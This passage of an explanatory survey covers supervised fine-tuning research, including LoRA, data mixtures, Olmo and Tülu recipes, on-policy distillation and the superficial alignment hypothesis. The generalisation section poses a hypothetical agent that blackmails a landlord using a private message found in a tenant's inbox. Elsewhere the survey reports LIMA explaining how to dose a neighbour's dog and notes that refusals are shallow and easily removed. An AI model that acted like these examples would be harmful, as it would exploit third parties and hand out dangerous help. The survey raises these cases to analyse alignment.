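where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank *r* is a small number such as 8. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096, *W*₀ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA usually taught models less programming and mathematics than full fine-tuning did, but preserved more of their other abilities. LoRA is therefore better suited to adjusting a model's behaviour on a small budget than to teaching it a difficult new skill.

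Developers usually apply LoRA throughout the network, but some layers may matter more than others. The correlations that Harada and colleagues found suggest that the middle layers matter more. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They split several OLMo 2 models into five blocks of layers each and put the LoRA parameters in only some of the blocks, keeping the total number of trainable parameters roughly constant.

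Like Harada and colleagues, they found that the last layers changed most. But tuning the middle layers worked best. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% with LoRA in the second block alone, compared with 28% with LoRA throughout. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models gained about three points. Tuning only the last block worked badly. The smallest model, for example, scored 13.5% that way, compared with 19% with LoRA throughout.

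Zhao and colleagues conclude that alignment is localised in the middle of the network. Their evidence is suggestive but leaves room for doubt. The best combination of blocks differed between models, and comparing the best of several combinations with a single baseline favours the combinations. The scores are also strangely low. Their 32-billion-parameter model reached only 32% on GSM8K, while the Tülu 3 team's 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% after supervised training. A result from such weak models may not hold under a good training recipe. When Zhao and colleagues instead swapped blocks between base and tuned models, scores on a knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Solving mathematics problems is also a poor measure of alignment with what users want.

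### Mixing the data

A developer also has to decide how much of each kind of data to include. The Tülu 3 team first found the best mixture for each skill, then combined the mixtures and adjusted the result. To see what each part of the data contributed, they retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with one part removed each time.

| Data removed | Average of all tests | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Safety |
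|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 95.2 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics data | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 93.5 |

Persona data are machine-written requests from invented people, each targeting a particular skill. Removing one part of the training data mostly hurt the skill it was meant to teach and left the others about the same. WildChat's real conversations mattered most for open-ended requests, which is some evidence that invented requests don't fully replace real ones. Removing any of these parts lowered the average score by only one or two points, even when performance on one skill collapsed.

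The Olmo 3 team took the opposite approach, adding up to 100,000 examples of each kind to a base of 100,000 reasoning examples. Skills interfered more in this setup, and persona data on precise instructions raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a programming score from 35.4 to 25.0. Every added dataset helped on at least one test, so the team kept some of each. These comparisons don't hold the amount of training fixed, so part of any gain may come from more data.

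### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Olmo 3, from late 2025, has one of the most fully documented training recipes. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version writes out its reasoning first. The table compares Olmo 3's supervised stage with that of Tülu 3, from a year earlier.

| Setting | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Think | Olmo 3 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, merged |
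| Epochs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Batch size | 128 examples | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens | 4 million tokens |
| Longest sequence | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Short examples | Padded | Packed | Packed | Packed |
| Total tokens | – | 3.4 billion | 45.4 billion | 45.2 billion |
| GPUs | 32 | 8–64 | 64 | 256 |

The biggest change is the length of the responses. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a newer model from the same institute, reports 2.9 million examples and 47.6 billion tokens for its Think version, and 2.2 million examples and 3.4 billion tokens for Instruct. A reasoning example is therefore about ten times as long as an ordinary one. Olmo Hybrid uses the same batch size, sequence length and number of epochs (two) as Olmo 3, but a lower learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for both versions.

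Olmo 3 chose its final Think models by training candidates at several learning rates, comparing them on benchmarks, and then asking the best ones informal questions, which it calls a "vibe-test". For the 32-billion-parameter model, it averaged the parameters of two candidates. Tülu 3 also tried averaging, but found it no better than picking the best single run.

Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning followed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger Think model scored 95.6% after the supervised stage and 96.1% at the end, so the later stages had little left to add. But two million demonstrations were far from enough to teach it to follow precise instructions. On IFBench, which tests this, it scored 37.0% after the supervised stage, 47.6% at the end, and 68.1% after a longer run of reinforcement learning.

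More demonstrations would not necessarily have helped. When the team continued supervised training on reasoning written by another strong model, Qwen3 32B, performance got worse. The same responses did help when the team paired each one with a poorer response and used the pairs for preference optimisation.

### Examples that models fail to learn

Even after training has converged, a model may not have learned all of its examples. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned models on their own training data. The researchers turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the correct option and plausible but wrong alternatives. The model answered each question five times, and an example counted as unlearned if the share of correct answers was below 0.2, which means all five answers were wrong.

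Across ten datasets, models failed to learn an average of 15.3% of their examples. The researchers identified five causes and tried a remedy for each:

| Cause | Remedy | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the background knowledge | More pretraining on relevant documents | Gains of 9.4 to 14.1 points on medical, legal and financial tests |
| The base model confidently believes something else | More pretraining on verified information | Gains of 1.6 to 2.8 points |
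| Similar examples contradict each other | Remove wrong ones and keep the rest in separate batches | Gains of 2.5 to 2.9 points |
| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | Shuffle the data and repeat what the model is forgetting | Gains of 1.2 to 1.5 points |
| Rare or complex patterns get too little training | Add epochs until the model stops improving | Gains of 1.8 to 1.9 points |

Training for more epochs did little to supply knowledge the model lacked. Demonstrations can't easily teach a model to answer questions about a subject it knows nothing about, so repeating them for that purpose mostly wastes compute.

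These failures can go unnoticed because a model's average score can improve while the same group of examples stays unlearned. Xue and colleagues say these examples tend to be rare cases, combinations of requirements, or questions that depend on specific knowledge. This is a problem for premise 2, that a model fitted to the examples responds in the same way to new requests, because the model doesn't fully fit the examples to begin with. The gaps are in unusual cases where users may most need help.

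The figure of 15.3% needs to be interpreted carefully. Choosing an option is different from writing a response, so a model might pick the wrong description of deep learning yet explain the subject well. It might also recognise a good email but write a poor one, since recognising one is easier. The format suits factual questions much better than requests with many good answers. Failing to learn an example is also harmless, or even useful, if the example is wrong.

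### Supervised training as a kind of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward determines how strongly to encourage each one. Wu, Zhou and colleagues show in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025; ICLR 2026) that the supervised update can be written in the same form. They use this to explain why supervised training often generalises less well than reinforcement learning.

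Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model writes the whole response *y* to instruction *x*, and let *y*\* be the demonstration. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which a quantity increases fastest as the parameters change. Leaving out the division by length, the gradient of the supervised loss is

∇*L* = −∇ log π(*y*\* | *x*)

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward *J*, whose gradient is

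∇*J* = E[*r*(*x*, *y*) × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)]

where *r* is the reward and E is the average over responses *y* that the model writes itself. To put the first formula in the form of the second, imagine letting the model write responses and counting only those identical to *y*\*. The model writes *y*\* with probability π(*y*\* | *x*), so dividing by this probability leaves the total unchanged:

∇*L* = −E[(**1**[*y* = *y*\*] / π(*y* | *x*)) × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)]

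The symbol **1**[*y* = *y*\*] equals 1 if the response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. Supervised training is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π(*y*\* | *x*) for an exact match and 0 for any other response, however good. In the Tanzania example, the probability of the whole response is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09, so the reward is about 11. If the model had given "Dod" a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.2, the reward would be about 1,100.

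Wu and colleagues argue that these huge rewards for unlikely responses make training unstable and lead the model to overfit. This overstates the problem, because supervised training never samples responses. The large reward and the small chance of earning it cancel exactly, and the push on the correct token's score can't exceed 1. But the derivation is right about the direction of the bias, since supervised training pushes hardest on the responses to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

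Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability:

*L* = −Σ *p̄*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

Here *p̄*ⱼ equals *p*ⱼ, but the software treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. This takes one line of code and changes the size of the gradient with respect to the correct token's score from 1 − *p* to *p*(1 − *p*).

| Token | *p* | Push in ordinary training | Push in Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
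|---|---|---|---|
| "Dod" | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| "oma" | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Closing marker | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A token the model considers nearly impossible | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model most strongly on tokens to which it assigns very low probability, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives those tokens almost no weight and concentrates on tokens with a probability of about one half.

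The researchers tuned five base models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Before tuning | Ordinary supervised training | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
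| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

Ordinary training sometimes lowered scores. On Olympiad problems, the smaller Qwen model fell from 15.9 to 12.6 with ordinary training but rose to 27.1 with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Dynamic Fine-Tuning also did better on most programming tests. In a further experiment, the researchers had the smaller Qwen model write its own solutions and used Dynamic Fine-Tuning to train it on the correct ones. The model averaged 35.4, compared with 32.0 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

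Dynamic Fine-Tuning fails where the model needs to learn something new. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, ordinary training raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%. This is expected, because the method gives little weight to tokens the model considers unlikely. If a model is sure that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, it gives "Dod", the start of "Dodoma", a tiny probability, so the correction has almost no effect. The method would probably also make some of the unlearned examples that Xue and colleagues describe harder to learn.

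The theory doesn't fully explain the gains either. The derivation calls for weighting by the probability of the whole response, but when the researchers tried that, the smaller Qwen model scored 15.8, no better than before tuning. They think this happened because the probabilities of whole responses are too small to provide a useful signal. Weighting each token separately works much better on mathematics, but it isn't the method the theory justifies. The researchers have not tested it on larger models or a broad range of tasks, so its value for a general assistant is unknown.

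### On-policy distillation

Another response to the limits of demonstrations is to have the student model write its own responses and a teacher model grade them. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares ordinary supervised training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. Similarly, a student model that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes has no examples of how to continue, and its errors can compound over a long response. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts, but the feedback is often only whether the final answer was right. Lu proposes that the teacher grade each step of the student's attempts, as a coach might grade each of a novice's moves.

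The method has four steps:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose.
3. Each token gets a score: log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes this as the most common version. Suppose the student answers "Dar es Salaam". The student gave "Dar" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, so its score is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3. After "Dar", both models give "es" a probability of 0.99, so the score for "es" is zero. The method penalizes the token where the answer went wrong, whereas a single reward for the whole answer would discourage every token in it.

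A score based on one token is only a rough guide, however. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) points out that a token gets the same score whether the student and teacher give it probabilities of 0.08 and 0.8 or of 0.0001 and 0.001, although the teacher's probability is high in the first case and both models' probabilities are very low in the second. Comparing the models' probabilities for every possible token avoids this problem but takes more computation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise that compares only the most likely tokens. *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that the teacher normally has to divide text into the same tokens as the student because it scores the student's tokens directly.

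The method takes much less computing than reinforcement learning. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that it brought a model to 70% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition in about 1,800 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of what reinforcement learning needed. Mathematics problems have clear right answers, so we can infer little from this result about how much computing it would take to teach a model to give good advice.

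By late 2026, on-policy distillation was common in developers' published recipes. *DIAL-OPD*, from October, calls it a standard component of post-training. Lambert lists MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that learned from several specialist teachers this way, and says the latest GPT models did too. But the method has mostly supplemented ordinary supervised training, which still comes first in the 2026 recipe from the first section.

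One reason to keep supervised training is that the common version of on-policy distillation scores only the tokens the student model generates. If the student never generates "Dodoma", it gets no direct training signal to do so, whereas a single demonstration provides one immediately.

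## Whether instruction tuning teaches only style

A few thousand demonstrations can turn a base model pretrained on trillions of tokens into a usable assistant. One explanation is that the base model already has an assistant's knowledge and skills, and tuning only changes its style. This explanation is also the best argument for premise 2.

People often confuse three claims in this debate. A behaviour is easy to elicit if a few examples or a short prompt bring it out. A change is shallow if it affects only the wording and layout of responses. A model is aligned if it does what its users want. A model may need only 1,000 examples to learn to write out its reasoning, but the change isn't shallow if the model can then solve problems it used to get wrong. A model can also quickly learn to give friendly, well-organised answers without learning to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for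 advice on drugging a neighbour's dog.

### The LIMA experiment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. On this view, a base model can produce many kinds of text, and tuning picks out the kind that an assistant writes.

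Their argument has three steps:

1. If tuning mostly teaches format, a small set of good examples should be enough.
2. A model tuned on 1,000 examples competes with models that had far more elaborate training.
3. So tuning probably does mostly teach format.

The conclusion depends on the quality of the test behind step 2, because a small dataset could also look sufficient if answers score well for their format and the test misses gaps in ability.

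Zhou and colleagues took 400 highly rated answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 200 articles from wikiHow, and 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and adapted 50 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. They wanted varied requests but a uniform style of answer, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. They then tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on these examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, without any preference data or reinforcement learning.

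Crowd workers compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

Some abilities needed very few examples. LIMA's training data contained no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges in six of ten test conversations. Adding 30 multi-turn conversations to the data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%.

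These results show that people often like the responses of a model tuned on 1,000 good examples, but they don't show where its abilities came from. Most of the models it was compared with had different base models, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of tuning. Zhou and colleagues relied on preferences and ratings, which are a poor test of mathematics or programming. They also acknowledge that the people who wrote the test prompts had been in significant contact with those who wrote the training prompts.

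LIMA was also not reliably safe. Its training data included 13 examples that partly or fully refused a request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten of those with malicious intent. When a user asked about slipping something into a barking dog's food, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

### Assistants without instruction tuning

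In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a tuned model with its base model one token at a time. The tuned model wrote a response, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which set the tone, organise the answer or begin a refusal.

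This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model was always continuing the tuned model's text. A few tokens can also matter a great deal. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which of the remaining moves to change could be very complicated.

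Lin and colleagues next tried to produce an assistant by prompting alone. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's request, containing a description of a good assistant and three example answers. With OpenAI's models as judges, the base Mistral 7B scored 4.63 out of 5 with this prompt, while its official instruction-tuned version scored 4.44. The weaker Llama 2 7B scored 4.33 with the prompt, slightly below its tuned version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

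In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models and found that it did less well. They used MT-Bench, which scores answers to two-part questions on a ten-point scale.

| Model | First question, base with URIAL | First question, tuned | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
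| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The gap on follow-ups is large partly because none of URIAL's examples has a second turn. Adding multi-turn examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Many of the tuned models had also been through preference training, so the table compares a short prompt with a whole training pipeline. When Zhao and colleagues used the same high-quality examples for prompting and for tuning, the two methods did almost equally well on first questions, but tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

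They also found that much of URIAL's success came from the decoding settings. With a repetition penalty and the most likely token always chosen, the base Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on first-turn questions without any examples, compared with 6.99 with URIAL.

Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on the responses in LIMA's dataset with the instructions deleted, so nothing in the training connected a request to its answer. An AI judge still preferred this model's responses to those of a normally tuned one 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean they were equally good. It preferred the base model's responses 2.4% of the time.

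To explain this, they tested whether models assign a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a good response to a different instruction. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%, so the base model could already match answers to requests. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, it may assign a higher probability to a tiramisu recipe than to a biography, but an even higher one to another request, such as one for a cake recipe. Training on responses alone makes answers in general more likely, and the model can already match them to requests.

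Tuning a base model on the wrong kind of answer can still make it follow general requests. Hewitt and colleagues showed this by tuning the same base model on one task at a time and testing it on general requests.

| Training | Win rate against normal instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
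| Chess games | 2.1% |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in prose. The chess model responded to almost every prompt with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues even got a win rate of 24.4% with no training, by adjusting the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made stopping more likely as the response grew, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 tokens.

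These models still lost most of their comparisons, so the shortcuts don't replace instruction tuning, but they show that basic instruction following is very easy to elicit. Developers now often include instruction data in the pretraining text, and some of this ability may have come from there. But the results were similar for OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any.

### Reasoning keeps improving

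Most of this evidence concerns the sort of request people make to a chatbot, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tasks with answers that can be marked right or wrong, including mathematics, coding and questions that take several steps. They tuned base models on increasing amounts of data and found that accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

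*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

If *b* were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The pattern must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it held over the tested range, up to about 10,000 examples.

GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. On both mathematics and multi-step questions, training on 100 examples was enough to fix most formatting errors, but reasoning errors continued to fall as the data grew. A quick read of the responses after 100 examples might therefore have missed the need for more training.

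Another of their experiments shows how a test can hide this difference. They tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of the test problems right and the mathematics version 46.5%. In a preference comparison judged by GPT-4o, the LIMA version won 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24%. AI judges often reward style, and LIMA's own evaluation also relied on preferences.

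This is strong evidence against the idea that a small dataset gets the best out of a model on every task. It is weaker evidence that tuning creates new abilities. A base model may be able to carry out each step of a problem, but unreliably, and more examples could make it more consistent. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) offers some support for this. On mathematics tests, it found substantial gains for small models but mixed and often marginal gains for large ones.

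Lambert accepts that post-training mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining, but he rejects the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he notes that reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can get a base model to write long chains of reasoning and do better on many other tests. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a similar result from supervised training, where training on 1,000 examples produced reasoning on a par with OpenAI's o1-preview. It explains the result much as LIMA did, arguing that the examples taught the model to put its existing ability into an explicit format. But if a format lets a model solve problems that it otherwise couldn't, the format is part of how the model reasons, and learning it is not a superficial change even if it is easy to elicit.

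Small datasets can also change how a model works. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), training on 363 long office tasks improved a model's performance on a programming benchmark, although none of the tasks involved software engineering. The model seemed to get better at keeping to its goal and checking its work, though the experiment can't establish that this caused the improvement.

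### Changing only the output layer

To measure how much of alignment is shallow, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, limited where a model could change. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. The output layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept everything before the output layer frozen and trained only an adjustment to the matrix:

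scores = (*W* + Δ*W*) × *h*

They chose Δ*W* to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. The adjusted model can choose different words, but it processes the preceding text exactly as the base model does. They use "superficial knowledge" to mean whatever this adjustment captures.

The table shows results for Llama 2 and its official chat version, which had both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

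| Test | Base model | Base with adjusted output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B (% correct) | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| School mathematics, 13B (% correct) | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, 7B (% true and informative) | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA, 13B (% true and informative) | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| Toxicity, 7B (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmfulness, 7B (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

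The adjustment reproduced all of the improvement in toxicity and harmfulness. The researchers calculated that it recovered an average of 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 58% of the gain in mathematics.

One problem asked for the total cost of 3 dozen donuts, 2 dozen cupcakes and 6 dozen cheesecakes, priced at $68, $80 and $55 per dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the adjusted output layer, it correctly calculated the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, but added these up to $894. The chat version gave the correct total, $694. The new style brought the model closer to the answer by correcting its method, but the model still made an addition error.

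Perfect safety scores on these tests don't mean that the model is aligned. Refusing openly harmful requests takes only a few words at the start of a response, which may be why a shallow change is enough to produce refusals and why further training can easily remove them. Training on LIMA's data, by contrast, raised the 7B model's harmfulness score from 3.84 to 4.63, perhaps because the model became more willing to answer requests of every kind.

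The definition is also questionable. A change confined to one layer can still be large, since the output matrix of Llama 2 7B contains about 131 million parameters. A small change elsewhere in the network might have a greater effect.

### The shortest program

In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring how much information a model needs to do a task well. They define the complexity of a task *T*, given a model with parameters θ, as

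*C*(*T*_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on *T*

A task includes a range of inputs and a way of scoring the outputs. The program's length includes its code and any prompt, training examples or extra parameters inside it, but not the model or standard software libraries. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks would need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

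The definition makes several kinds of evidence comparable, because a program can contain a prompt, as in URIAL, a small set of training examples, as in LIMA, or a set of LoRA parameters. The model itself is used to compress the text, so a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. In the earlier Tanzania example, "Dod" had a probability of 0.2 and would take 2.3 bits, while "oma", at 0.9, would take only 0.15. Examples to which the model already assigns high probability therefore add little to the program's length.

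Before any adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs hardly improved on that. For translation from English to French, 499 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. Following precise instructions took more information, and scores on IFEval kept improving until programs reached a little over a megabyte.

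Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score. The pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed one of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to either model, because post-training had already made the performance accessible.

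But post-training also raised the best scores the models could reach. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. This is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training only makes existing performance easier to reach, although there may be a better program for the pretrained model that nobody has found. Post-training also used training data for both tests, which would shorten the programs needed afterwards.

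All these lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in general. The researchers also have no good way to estimate how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, so they measured only half of the hypothesis. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone could write a 545-byte program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch.

### What the new definition settles

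Task complexity resolves the apparent conflict between LIMA and the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can be enough for good performance even if the best performance takes much more information, so both findings can be true for different target scores. But this makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on how long a "short" program can be or how low a "high" score can be, so their version no longer implies that a few examples will get the best performance from a model.

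They also reply to Chen and colleagues by showing that training only the output layer gives neither short programs nor high accuracy on GSM8K. This is a good reason not to use the output layer to measure how little information tuning adds. It doesn't answer Chen and colleagues' other question, whether tuning changes how a model processes a problem or only how it words the answer, because a few hundred bytes of information could do either.

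A short program also does not prove that the model had the ability before training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose judging this by what the base model could produce within a practical number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, so training that makes it succeed every time elicits an ability it already had. If the base model would never find the solution in any feasible number of attempts, the training has created a new ability. Li and Liu expect much of instruction following, format and style to be elicitation, but argue that supervised training can also create abilities when the demonstrations contain something the model could not have found itself.

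Training can do something between teaching a model new facts and eliciting facts it already knows. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), models learned the identifier codes of medical terms fastest when they already partly knew the codes but could not reliably produce them.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model absorbs from its training data. They record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, subtract the final model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences. If the losses on four examples were 5, 2, 1 and 1 bits and the final loss was 1 bit, the model would have absorbed 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5 bits. They argue that this total grows differently with more data when training elicits an existing ability than when it teaches a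 new one, though accuracy can rise in the same way either way. The distinction matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to draw out a dangerous ability that the model already has.

None of these measures shows whether a model does what its users want. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that models are "adapted" to a task rather than aligned, to avoid confusion with AI safety. Pretraining text contains liars and bullies as well as helpful experts, so a base model can imitate all of them, and a short program might make it imitate any one of them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the internal patterns behind such character traits form early in pretraining and still affect the model after post-training, which mostly strengthens or weakens them.

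Pretraining on data meant to instill good character doesn't remove the need for tuning either. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model trained on such data scored 52.1% on a test of desired values at the end of pretraining, and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after supervised training.

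The result hardest to reconcile with premise 2 comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who trained a model on examples in which every response was a poem. The model still answered ordinary questions sensibly and without verse, because it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. That was useful here, since a poem is a poor answer to most ordinary questions. But if a developer's examples all show the model saying when it is unsure, the model might drop that habit just as easily on requests unlike the ones in its training data.

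## Whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations

Premise 2 is that a model fitted to its examples responds in the same way to new requests, which can be new in several ways. If the training data includes polite emails to landlords, "Boiler dead, write to the landlord for me" may be only a new wording of a request in the data. A complaint to an airline is a new task, though it calls for similar skills. A model running as an agent with access to the tenant's inbox might find a message about the landlord's affair while drafting the email, and could use it to blackmail the landlord into fixing the heating. That is a new kind of situation, because the tenant neither asked for blackmail nor ruled it out, and nothing in the training data resembles the choice.

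The alignment argument depends on behaviour carrying over in all these cases. Developers can deal with new wordings and tasks with fairly little effort by putting more of them in the training data, as FLAN and its successors did. But they can't list every kind of situation in advance, and an agent can do a lot of harm in one that nobody foresaw.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) argues that training may fail out of distribution because the examples cover too few contexts or because they fit more than one motive. For example, a model that is polite to a landlord out of concern for the landlord and one that is polite because it gets results may write identical emails. If two ways of responding give the same output for every instruction in the training data, they have the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. How the tuned model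 behaves in other situations then depends on something other than the examples, such as what it learned in pretraining.

### Whether supervised training only memorises

Models given supervised training have a reputation for doing badly outside their training data, largely because of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with supervised training of a Llama 3.2 model that reads text and images, then continued with either more supervised training or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

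One task was a card game in which the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but the test prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was finding a route through city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Chu and colleagues also changed the images. They trained on black cards and tested on red ones, and trained on New York and tested on other cities.

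| What changed in the test | Starting model | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the face cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Names of the directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
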